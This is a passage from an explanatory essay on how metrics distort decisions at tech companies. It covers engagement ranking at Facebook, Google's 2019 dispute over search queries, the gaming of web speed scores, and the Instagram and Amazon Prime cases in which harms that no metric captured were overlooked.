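This is an adversarial failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and an ordinary A/B test could hardly have detected it. A party writes one set of posts for everybody, so users in both the treatment and control groups see the angrier ones. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of ranking on readers but misses most of its effect on writers. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about long-term ranking experiments generally. They also report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, compared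 those with the new ranking to a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. That result is evidence against the benefit Zuckerberg had hoped for, but it provides little evidence about harm from the posts themselves, because people in the holdout could see the angrier posts too.

Some of the harm would also have fallen on people who don't use Facebook. A Polish voter who has never had an account still has to choose among parties that have become more negative, but neither usage metrics nor user surveys include that voter.

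Facebook publicly denied that its ranking had caused these divisions. Spokesperson Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that research showed meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively from leaked material and argued that a company can reasonably reject a researcher's proposal when the fix has worse drawbacks than the problem.

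Stone's reply is fair, but it doesn't address the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the new metric rewarded divisive posts and led publishers to make more of them. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook, and its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had a reason to complain. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for the party's tone. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and Facebook's later changes suggest that it accepted at least part of the argument.

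In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped favoring political and health posts for the comments and shares they were likely to get as people passed them on. An internal memo from that April shows that Zuckerberg resisted extending this change to other topics if it would lower MSI. Facebook also cut the weight of the "Angry" reaction from 5 to 1.5, and then to zero in September 2020. If all the reactions to the insult in the table were angry, this last change would lower its score from 1.10 to 0.80, which is still higher than the dinner photo's score. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher in the feed because they were likely to attract comments or shares.

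Engagement is still central to these feeds. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that the company's models help select the content a person is most likely to engage with. X published new weights in August 2026, and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a predicted reply has ten times the weight of a predicted like.

### Surveys and quality scores

Cunningham and colleagues examined the main alternatives at a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and several academics. A *quality score* measures a trait of a post that doesn't depend on who sees it, such as how informative or spammy it is. Some scores come from paid raters and others from software trained on their ratings. In an *item-level survey*, a random sample of users answers questions about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. Because few people answer, five of the seven platforms were already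 training models to predict what everyone else would have said.

Both methods add information that engagement lacks. Many participants had found that low-quality posts tend to get more engagement, especially on politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis found that users were more likely than average to call the 1% to 2% of posts with the widest reach "bad for the world". In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, using predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Platforms can also get better information from behavior itself. Facebook found that comments that attracted engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. It also found that clicks on the small X that hides a post helped it identify inflammatory material.

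Using quality scores usually reduces engagement somewhat in the short term, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did. Participants generally believed that many quality scores raise retention in the long run. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Predicted survey answers are also a weak guide to people's actual answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the two. If both follow a normal distribution, the prediction correctly places a post above or below average only about 56% of the time. Predictions can still help a platform select posts in bulk, since picking the top tenth by predicted answer would raise the average actual answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, but they would often be wrong about individual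 posts.

Small changes in wording can also change survey results. Platforms got significantly different answers when they asked people whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would make *people* angry. People are also reluctant to give ratings below four out of five, which may be why one YouTube survey offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Surveys about a platform as a whole, or about life in general, avoid the problem of judging one post at a time, but their results barely change when the ranking does. Even the switch to MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Large changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a test needs about 6,300 answers in each group. For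 an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. Most companies could never collect that many, so their tests would often miss an effect that small.

### The case for trusting what people do

Even so, behavior is easy to record, and the data covers nearly everyone. A person who watches a video for ten minutes also gives up that time, while answering a survey takes almost no effort, and the answer may describe the person the respondent would like to be. Someone who asks for more science and less celebrity gossip may enjoy the gossip more.

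In the platforms' long tests, feeds built on behavior also kept people using a platform more than chronological feeds did. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 internal presentation in which a Facebook employee called the evidence in favor of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", but also thought that ranking made friendships on Facebook shallower. Turning ranking off can also make feeds worse. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This is not evidence for ranking by engagement alone, because the normal feeds also used quality scores.

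Rejecting clicks as a measure of what people want also risks paternalism. The company has to choose another measure, and it may confuse its own tastes or interests with those of its users. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover word for limiting the spread of conservative videos. Parscale had an obvious interest in saying so, but a company could misuse any quality score in a similar way, and users could not easily find out.

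Surveys do not remove this danger, because the company writes the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

Letting people set their own feeds would be more respectful. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that ranks posts by values each user chooses and weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could use it to build feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from the engagement-based feeds. Ziv Epstein, the first author of the study of 715 X users, warns that such feeds might do little more than echo people's tastes. The Twitter audit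 gives some support to that worry, since ranking posts by participants' own ratings left attacks on their opponents in place.

On most platforms, only a few percent of people use such controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Making controls easier to find can increase their use a great deal, by as much as tenfold on one platform. But the default setting may matter more than anything users decide. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two defaults for an option to hide like counts. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when it was already on. Neither figure shows what share of people want like counts hidden, but Meta still had to choose a default.

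## How teams come to serve the number

BuzzFeed and the Polish parties changed what they posted because Facebook's ranking rewarded some posts more than others. Employees respond similarly to a metric when their bonus, promotion or budget depends on it, which is the pressure Campbell's law describes. But a team can also come to focus on a metric without any reward. For example, members who spend a year in meetings about recipe views may stop thinking about cooking.

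### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In models with a single task, the main danger of weak incentives is that people work too little. With several tasks, the employer also has to worry about which ones people work on.

Here is a simplified version. An editor at the recipe app spends a hours a day on getting people to open recipes and b hours on correcting mistakes in them. The company can count recipe views but can't easily measure how many dinners a correction saves. The editor finds both tasks equally worthwhile and gets a bonus of w for each hour's worth of extra views. The editor chooses a and b to maximize

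(6 + w)a + 6b − ½(a² + b² + ab)

The last part, the cost of effort, includes the product ab because an hour spent on one task leaves the editor with less energy for the other. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a = 4 + 4w/3 and b = 4 − 2w/3. Each increase in the bonus therefore adds time to the first task and takes half as much from the second.

Suppose a recipe view is worth more when the recipe is correct, so that the company's benefit is a × b:

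| Bonus (w) | Hours on views (a) | Hours on corrections (b) | Benefit (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A weak incentive is best, even ignoring the cost of the bonus. With the largest bonus, the editor works 50% longer than with no bonus and produces nothing of value, while the dashboard shows record views. If corrections matter more, so that the benefit is a × b², it falls from 64 with no bonus to 54 with a bonus of 1.5, so the company should pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom concluded more generally that a fixed wage can be best even when some of the work is easy to measure.

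This assumes that the editor is willing to do useful work without a bonus and that the tasks compete. If correcting recipes made it easier to attract readers, a bonus for views would increase the time spent on both. Holmström and Milgrom also include measurement noise and employees who dislike risk. They find that when tasks compete and one is hard to measure, that is a reason to weaken the incentive for the other too.

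They also propose dividing the work differently. If one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, the company can give the first person strong incentives without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure.

Product teams rarely get a bonus per click, but the model applies to anything an employee values, including promotion, a larger team or credit for launches. Kessler studied the last of these at Amazon.

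### When people forget that the number is a proxy

The editor in the model always knows that corrections matter but neglects them because the bonus makes something else more attractive. In *surrogation*, by contrast, managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Psychologists describe a broader habit of answering an easy question in place of a hard one, such as "Did views go up?" instead of "Are people cooking more?"

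Suppose a designer improves the recipe app's search so that people find a suitable dish on the first try. Recipe views drop from 4 to 3 per user, and the team records the idea as a failure because it has forgotten why it started counting views. Nobody has manipulated anything or expects a bonus.

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), who introduced the term, tested the role of pay. Participants played managers at a company with a stated strategy and measures of how well it was doing. Some were paid based on one measure and others on several. Participants paid on several measures were less likely than those paid on one to make decisions as if a measure were the strategy, perhaps because having several makes it obvious that none of them is the goal itself.

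Incentives can therefore cause surrogation as well as divert effort, so it is hard to tell from outside which has happened. The difference should appear when the reward ends. An editor who only wanted the bonus would go back to correcting recipes, while one who had come to see the number as the goal might keep trying to raise it.

Later experiments tested remedies other than pay. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped choose the strategy. *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) found that letting people explain their performance in words alongside the numbers also helps. Both remedies make people think about the goal separately from its measure.

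It is unclear how strong these effects would be in a product team. Someone in an experiment reads briefly about an invented company, so the measure is a large part of what they know about it. A product manager uses the product and reads complaints, which should make surrogation less likely. But the manager may also see the same chart every morning for years, and no laboratory experiment reproduces that. The experiments are good evidence that pay and the choice of measures can change how people think about a goal, but they don't show how many of a company's decisions are affected.

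Using several measures may remind a team that views are not the goal, but if none of them captures whether the recipes are correct, the team still has an incentive to neglect corrections.

### Google's dispute over search queries

People who can list ways to raise a metric while hurting users understand that the metric is not the goal. Ben Gomes, then the head of Google Search, wrote such a list in a March 2019 email. The email became public in 2023 as evidence at the trial in which the U.S. government accused Google of monopolizing search.

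Google kept its search and advertising teams apart, much as Holmström and Milgrom would recommend. The ads team worked toward revenue, which is easy to measure, and the search team was supposed to focus on good results. But revenue also depends on how many searches people make. Nick Fox, the head of product for search, compared the business to a factory in which the ads team controlled the price of each widget and the search team controlled the quantity. Fox thought the ads team felt that it was doing all it could on price while the search team was not doing enough on quantity.

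Fox wrote this in a thread that began on February 1, 2019, after finance staff asked for three to four million more daily desktop users in Germany and the United States, on top of a company-wide goal of 1.85 billion. Shashi Thakur, an engineering leader in search, refused to commit to such a precise figure because nothing in the product could deliver it. Thakur compared search to a shopping mall where each store is a task the user wants to complete and each product they look at is a query. If the mall helps people find what they need, they look at fewer products per visit but come back more often. Thakur wrote that the team could not fine-tune the number of daily users without "hacking" engagement, or the number of queries without giving up its work on making searches efficient. Zito and colleagues later measured a similar tradeoff in Google's recommendation tests.

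The company was also about to adopt a target of increasing commercial queries, searches by people who may want to buy something, by 2%. Fox suggested that changes that made searches more efficient need not count against the target. Teams would then no longer have been penalized for saving users a search, but they would still have earned credit only for adding searches. Thakur objected that both kinds of change affected the same product and the same user.

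On February 5, two advertising executives declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well below plan. In the announcement, forwarded in Fisher and Dischler (2019), *Fwd: CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*, they listed slow query growth as the first cause, followed by late launches of advertising changes and weak demand from some advertisers. They asked the search and Chrome browser teams to urgently investigate the missing queries. They also asked recipients to keep the message private because Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

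The next morning, Gomes replied to Fox that search was "getting too close to the money" (*Re: Getting ridiculous*, 2019). Gomes supported aiming for more queries and more users, and was willing to help find out why queries were falling, but not to help make up the lost revenue. Gomes ended the email by worrying that "growth is all we are thinking about".

The code yellow ended after seven weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran advertising, told Gomes that "heroic" work on revenue per thousand searches had solved the immediate problem, but that queries were still weak and the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes drafted an annoyed reply and showed it to Fox and Thakur. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report from the trial, gives its list of easy ways to increase queries at users' expense:

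- turn off spelling correction
- turn off improvements to ranking
- place refinements, which are suggestions for narrower searches, all over the page

The first two would make people search again because the first attempt had failed, as the Bing ranking bug did. The third would tempt them into searches they had not planned. Gomes added that using queries to decide on launches would have a "subtly bad effect" even if Google ruled out the bad ideas. Suppose a team has time for only one of two harmless projects. One answers more questions on the first try and cuts queries by 1%, and the other suggests related topics and adds 1%. Without doing anything wrong, a team judged on queries will choose the second every time.

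According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes, called as a witness by Google, testified that the list contained "things that we would never do" and that the draft came from a moment of annoyance. Gomes did not believe it was ever sent to Raghavan, and also said that Google had no way of growing queries directly except by improving search. Read literally, that last statement contradicts the draft, but it makes sense if Gomes meant ways Google would be willing to use.

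### What Google counted instead

Google then moved from queries to "semantic user needs", a metric that counts similar queries from one visit as one need. Searching for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" counts as one need, and a later search for a restaurant would count as a second. Gomes said the number should rise when Google becomes useful for more purposes, even if queries fall.

The new metric would remove most of the reward for the first two items on Gomes's list, since someone who has to retype a misspelled search still has only one need. It would do less to discourage the third, because a page full of suggestions could lead people to new topics. It also counts a need when somebody searches for it, whether or not they find what they wanted. It's a better proxy for the same reason that sessions per user was better at Bing, but it still measures use.

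It is less clear how the change came about. The Star reports that Gomes and Raghavan met and agreed to drop queries as the metric, but in court Gomes could not remember whether they had settled it in a meeting. On February 4, the day before the code yellow, the search team was already developing a metric of user "journeys" per daily user, so the dispute may have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

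By late April, Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a set of slides on the company's commercial targets, set a goal of increasing commercial visits. The slides also warn that it is easy to produce short-term query growth that is bad for users and for the long term. This warning matches Gomes's objection and may have been adopted from it.

### The pressure after the change

Even with a new metric for search, Google still needed revenue. In Dischler (2019), *Re: Important SQV Update*, a thread from April and May, executives discussed a change to Chrome's address bar that had reduced the number of searches. The change had been live for seven months, and every team, including advertising, had approved it in advance. Anil Sabharwal of Chrome wrote that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. When Chrome undid it for a test group, some users in the group noticed and reported a bug.

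Jerry Dischler, one of the two executives who had declared the code yellow, nevertheless asked whether Chrome should reconsider a rollback. Advertising was short of its revenue plan. Dischler wrote that the sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter and that a fall in the share price would hurt morale everywhere. He also did not want to "poison the culture of any team" and asked what would be best for Google overall. Sabharwal resisted and offered other changes, including better search suggestions, meant to help users and increase queries.

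It is unclear from the thread whether Google undid the change. But Sabharwal conceded that if the Chrome team had known how many queries would be lost, it probably would not have launched the feature until other launches could make up the loss. So the pressure was affecting decisions about useful features even though nobody proposed sabotaging search. When a team never releases a feature because it would reduce queries, there is much less evidence than when it releases one that harms users.

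The emails suggest that some people on the advertising side also worried about users. In October 2018, Raghavan had warned in an email that engineers and product managers wanted to quit because they thought Google paid "lip service to the user experience" while squeezing out revenue, and he promised to make the point forcefully (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018). At the trial, Gomes said that the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run.

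None of this shows that Google made its search results worse on purpose. Google told Bloomberg that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024) quotes a court filing in which Google denies using monopoly power to degrade search. Near Media's *Is Google's engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* argues that the "engagement hackers" inside Google won sometime between 2019 and 2024. Raghavan took over search from Gomes in 2020, but the 2019 emails cannot establish what Google did afterwards or why.

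According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the court cited an internal study which found that Google could lower the quality of search without losing revenue. The study doesn't show that Google did so, but the finding matters for measurement. Bing switched to sessions per user on the assumption that dissatisfied people would search there less. If users have no better alternative, a company can harm them and see little change in how often they return. It then depends even more on people like Gomes to object before the metrics change.

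### Speed scores and the developers who chase them

Gomes could change the metric from inside the company, but outside developers have much less influence over the scores Google publishes, and often less reason to care what they represent. Google measures how fast web pages feel with metrics called Core Web Vitals, and its Lighthouse tool scores a page's speed out of 100. Gomes testified that Google had encouraged faster pages by giving them a slight boost in search rankings, so a website can gain visitors by appearing fast in Google's measurements.

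Rosenthal (2024), an engineer who works on speed metrics for Chrome, describes consultants who sell a Lighthouse score of 100. Their code detects when Lighthouse is loading the page and gives it a stripped-down version with different images and far fewer scripts. Real visitors still get the same slow page. The site's owner also loses Lighthouse's advice on what to fix, because the tool is testing a page that visitors never see.

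Other methods exploit gaps in what a metric covers. Largest Contentful Paint (LCP) records when the largest image or block of text appears. Chrome's engineers had to exclude large images with almost no detail, because such an image can appear early and count as the main content while the visitor is still waiting for the actual content. Interaction to Next Paint (INP) measures the delay between a click or key press and the next visible update. Some people advise developers to have the page return control to the browser immediately after every important input, before doing the work the user asked for.

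Suppose a click on "Add to basket" starts 300 milliseconds of work. If the browser can update the screen after 20 milliseconds and do the work afterwards, INP may record 20 milliseconds instead of 300, even though the basket takes at least as long to change. This can be good design if the early update shows that the page has registered the click. Rosenthal objects to doing it everywhere, which slows down responses overall. On a very busy page it doesn't improve the metric either, because the postponed work delays the next response.

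Rosenthal's third example is frameworks, the shared code developers use to build web pages. Their makers compete on a benchmark that includes sorting a huge list of very simple items. Some may put too much effort into that task and overlook bigger causes of delay, such as recalculating the page's layout unnecessarily.

Only the Lighthouse trick requires an intent to deceive. Rosenthal thinks most web developers rely on standard metrics because they lack the time and knowledge to assess speed as a whole, which is closer to surrogation than to cheating. Kadlec, a web performance specialist, says work on speed can now feel like an effort to appease the search engine. One honest fix Kadlec describes improved a site's LCP by quite a bit and made the metric more stable, but had no effect on users.

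Neither Kadlec nor Rosenthal wants to abandon the scores. Kadlec believes that Core Web Vitals have done far more good than harm, and Rosenthal credits the framework benchmark with catching several changes that would have slowed browsers. Rosenthal also declines to say that the metrics are no longer good. A developer can reach a Lighthouse score of 100 by speeding up a page for everyone or only for Lighthouse, and Google can tell the difference only by also measuring what ordinary visitors experience.

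## How a dashboard can hide an ethical choice

In the Google emails, executives argued openly about whether a metric was leading them to treat users badly. Many decisions involve no such argument. A metric can make a decision about how to treat people look like a technical result, so the people making it may not notice that it is an ethical choice, or may find it easy to avoid saying so.

### How the ethical question drops out

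Suppose a staff nutritionist notices that the recipe app recommends crash diets to teenagers who have been reading about weight loss, and proposes that it stop. The team tests the change, and recipe views per teenager fall by 0.9%. The team's rule is to ship a change only if views go up, so the dashboard marks this one as a failure and the app keeps recommending crash diets to teenagers.

The dashboard had no metric for teenagers who stop eating properly, so that harm had no weight in this decision. If a company scores a change by multiplying each measured effect by a weight and adding up the results, leaving a harm out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Nobody at the company had studied the harm and concluded that it didn't matter, but the score would have been the same if they had.

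The nutritionist might persuade the team to add a row for complaints from parents. The team would then treat a question of right and wrong as a trade-off between numbers, and discuss how many recipe views one complaint is worth. This is often sensible, because most changes help some people and make things worse for others. But here the team would be assuming that enough extra views would make it acceptable to recommend a crash diet to a 14-year-old, which the nutritionist denies.

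People also rely on a threshold instead of taking responsibility for the decision themselves. Somebody wrote the rule a year earlier with button colors in mind. The analyst applied it and the manager accepted the result, so nobody decided that the app should recommend crash diets to teenagers.

Finally, a selected number can reassure outsiders. When a journalist asks about teenagers' health, the company replies that 92% of its recipes meet official nutrition guidelines. This is true, but it leaves out which recipes the app shows to a teenager who wants to lose weight.

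The historian Theodore Porter explains in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why people in charge might want to follow a rule instead of their own judgment. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." U.S. Army engineers, for example, developed strict cost-benefit rules for dams and flood defenses largely because powerful opponents kept challenging their projects. French state engineers had more secure authority and could rely more on their own judgment. In Porter's account, people whom others don't trust turn to numbers, which can protect them without being especially accurate.

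Business ethics researchers Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argue in *Ethical Fading* (2004) that people deceive themselves about the moral side of a decision until it looks like an ordinary business matter, and that euphemisms help them do it. An experiment they published in 1999 suggests that a number can help too, by giving people something to calculate. Participants played managers who had agreed to cut pollution. Those who faced a small fine for breaking the agreement broke it more often than those who faced no fine, and were more likely to see the question as a business decision.

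The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned with how people change over time. *Value Capture* (2024) describes people with rich and subtle values who enter an institution that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and come to reason with that version instead. Someone who joined the recipe app to help people eat well may start to judge a week by whether views went up. This resembles surrogation, but it changes what people want for themselves as well as how they understand their employer's strategy.

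Porter's officials may know what they are choosing, while Tenbrunsel and Messick's managers no longer see it. A company could help managers who have overlooked a harm by giving them more information about it, but that would do little for managers who already know and can defend themselves with a number. Records from Instagram, Amazon and Facebook are unusually direct evidence of what people knew. Most of this evidence is allegations, testimony and leaked documents, and courts have ruled on only a small part of it.

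### Instagram's "Take a Break"

In December 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, a reminder to pause after scrolling for a set time. For almost three years it stayed off unless a teenager turned it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, testified about why under subpoena in August 2026, at a trial in Oakland. In that trial, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Instagram's owner, Meta, of designing its products to addict children and misleading the public about it.

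According to MLex (2026), Volichenko's team wanted the reminder on by default. Team members thought it unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so they proposed it only for the youngest users, when they joined at 13, but leadership refused. Volichenko testified, "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

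Volichenko also described a lot of fear that these measures of use would drop sharply, because several levels of leadership would then have to report the decline upward and explain it. Nobody had measured such a drop. Managers who switched on the reminder would have had to explain any fall in use, but those who left it off had nothing to explain, because the core metrics did not record whether a teenager wanted to stop scrolling and couldn't.

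Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta and the states' first witness, gave an even clearer example of a harm without a metric. Meta requires users to be at least 13. *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that tens of thousands of younger children were on Instagram, and that there were "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users the company suspected of being under 13. He added that Meta had some of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts. If so, Meta could build this kind of detection when it considered the problem important enough.

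Béjar also testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long. In written answers to the U.S. Senate, Facebook (2021) had described its evaluations as holistic and not dependent on any single goal or metric. Both accounts can be true, because an employee can have several goals that are nearly all about usage.

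Instagram did publish a number about Take a Break. When the feature launched, Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, wrote that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. The figures that emerged at the trial were far lower because they had a different denominator, the group of people that a percentage is a share of:

| Figure | Who it counts | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
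| More than 90% | Teenagers who kept the reminder on | Teenagers who had turned it on |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who used the feature at one point | All teenage users |
| Less than 0.165% | Teenagers who turned it on and then took the break | All teenage users |

Suppose an app has a million teenage users and 18,000 of them turn on a reminder. If 90% of those keep it on, 16,200 teenagers have it, or 1.6% of the total. If 1,650 of them then take a break when the reminder appears, it has worked for about one teenager in 600. All of these percentages can be correct at once. (Instagram's own figures come from different dates and measures, so they do not combine this neatly.)

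The 90% figure suggested that teenagers who chose the reminder did not mind it. Parents needed one of the other two figures to judge whether their child was likely to be using it. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that Mosseri confirmed in court that parents had no way of knowing that only 1% to 2% of teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed this.

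Volichenko nevertheless declined to call the company's communication about the tool a sham. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, Volichenko said under cross-examination that the communication was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, but that the goal was not ambitious enough. Volichenko also agreed that even such a low rate meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

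Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," he testified, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), adding that the company had gone ahead anyway. He also said that the reminder had helped less than Instagram had hoped and was one of many safety features. He said its early numbers no longer mattered because Instagram had made it the default for teenagers in 2024. The states' lawyer replied that Instagram did so only after the states had sued.

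Use of the reminder, like use of Meta's option to hide like counts, depended heavily on the default, so neither low use before 2024 nor high use since shows whether teenagers want it. Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, acknowledged that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it was not the default. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions on, but anyone under 16 needs a parent's consent to turn them off. Whether the reminder should be on depends partly on how far to protect young people from their own habits, which can't be determined from adoption figures.

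The trial ended in its second week, on August 26, when Meta agreed to a settlement. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that the company will pay at least $12.1 billion over 10 years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections. The agreement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. Because the case settled, the trial produced no verdict on whether Meta had misled anyone and no finding about why it refused the default. Volichenko's account of the refusal is sworn testimony from one former employee.

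### Amazon Prime's sign-up page

Amazon's case is different because the company had measured the harm. In 2023, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how it enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) quotes many internal documents, but it gives only the FTC's account of them, and most of the numbers are blacked out in the public version.

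Shoppers checking out on Amazon saw a large button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it enrolled them in a free trial of Prime, which became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. To decline, they had to find a much less prominent link. The FTC alleges that millions of people joined without meaning to. Some customers who cancelled told Amazon in surveys that they had never intended to sign up, and in September 2020 the company estimated how many subscribers didn't know they had subscribed.

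Amazon's designers and researchers proposed what they called clarity improvements. The FTC describes four rounds:

| Year | What staff proposed or tested | What followed, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A button offering a free trial, a simple "No Thanks", and the price outside the fine print | The changes reduced sign-ups in a test, and the Prime organization ended the project |
| 2019 | Changes to make Prime as easy to decline as to join, discussed with senior executives | Senior vice president Russell Grandinetti allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups" |
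| 2020 | A clear button for declining, a visible price, and a sign-up button that mentioned Prime or the free trial, all introduced in September | Subscriptions fell, Prime was going to miss its financial goals, and executives reversed the changes in December |
| 2021 | New standards for signing up and cancelling | Prime's leaders first advised against abrupt changes, then Amazon made some under pressure from American and European regulators |

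The FTC also claims that Amazon's leaders had the improvements undone every time, but that does not fit its own account of 2021.

Amazon judged the Prime organization largely by its number of subscribers, and a separate group, Shopping Design, partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. Shopping Design had much of the evidence about accidental sign-ups but no authority over the sign-up page. When the two groups met in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. According to a 2020 memo, clarity projects reduced the number of members, so they always ranked too low for anyone to carry them out.

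A company can measure a harm carefully and still give it no weight, if the measurement is not part of its decision rule. Adding the harm to a dashboard does not affect launch decisions when only the other metrics can block or approve a launch. The claim that a harm without a metric carries no weight is therefore too narrow.

Suppose 100,000 shoppers see each version of a sign-up page. With the old version, 5,000 join, including 1,000 by mistake. With the new version, which shows the price clearly, 4,000 join, all on purpose. The dashboard shows a 20% fall in sign-ups, although everyone who wanted to join did so. In a real test, the visible price would also put off some people who would have been glad to join, and the sign-up count would not show how much of the fall came from losing them and how much came from preventing mistakes.

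In a 2020 document, Amazon staff also called the company's approach short-sighted because its experiments focused on sign-ups and paid members, with the existing page as the baseline. That page enrolled people by accident, so almost any clear page would look like a loss in comparison. By using it as the baseline, Amazon treated accidental subscribers as something it was entitled to keep. The staff proposed that Amazon consider members' trust and the value of the brand instead.

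The wording of the documents also changed the question. A memo from early 2021 discussed how much "friction" to add to the sign-up process, given the loss of members. "Friction" here meant telling people more clearly what they were buying, and it is the kind of euphemism that Tenbrunsel and Messick had in mind. Other employees avoided such language. One wrote to Jamil Ghani, the vice president who ran Prime, that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money. The FTC said in its opening statement at trial that Ghani responded by consulting an attorney and saying that he would coach the employee on what to write in emails, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*.

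A judge decided part of this case on September 17, 2025, ruling that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing all of Prime's important terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that the judge left the jury to decide whether Amazon disclosed the terms clearly, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. The judge also held that two executives, Ghani and senior vice president Neil Lindsay, would be liable for any violations the FTC proved against Amazon, because they had known about the alleged problems or been recklessly indifferent to them.

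Amazon settled for $2.5 billion on the fourth day of the trial, so the jury never reached a verdict. The FTC says that $1.5 billion will go to refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrollment or difficulty in cancelling. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani neither admit nor deny the allegations. An Amazon spokesperson said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law", according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). No court has found that Amazon rejected clearer pages to protect its sign-ups, but the documents the FTC quotes are strong evidence that it did.

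Before the settlement, Amazon argued that only a small percentage of customers misunderstood how to join or cancel (Fortune, 2025). The FTC instead cited a count in the millions. In Oakland, Meta's lawyer used the count, converting about two in every 1,000 teenagers into hundreds of thousands. All of these figures may be accurate, but each side chose the form that suited it. A percentage shows how well a page works for a typical shopper, but a company also needs the count to know how many people need a refund.

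### A limit on a Facebook proposal

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on false and divisive content, presented several proposals to Mark Zuckerberg and then described the meeting to colleagues in a memo. Facebook had already stopped boosting political and health posts for being likely to spread through reshares, and Hagey and Horwitz report that one proposal would have extended this change to other topics. In early tests, the change had reduced the spread of false content.

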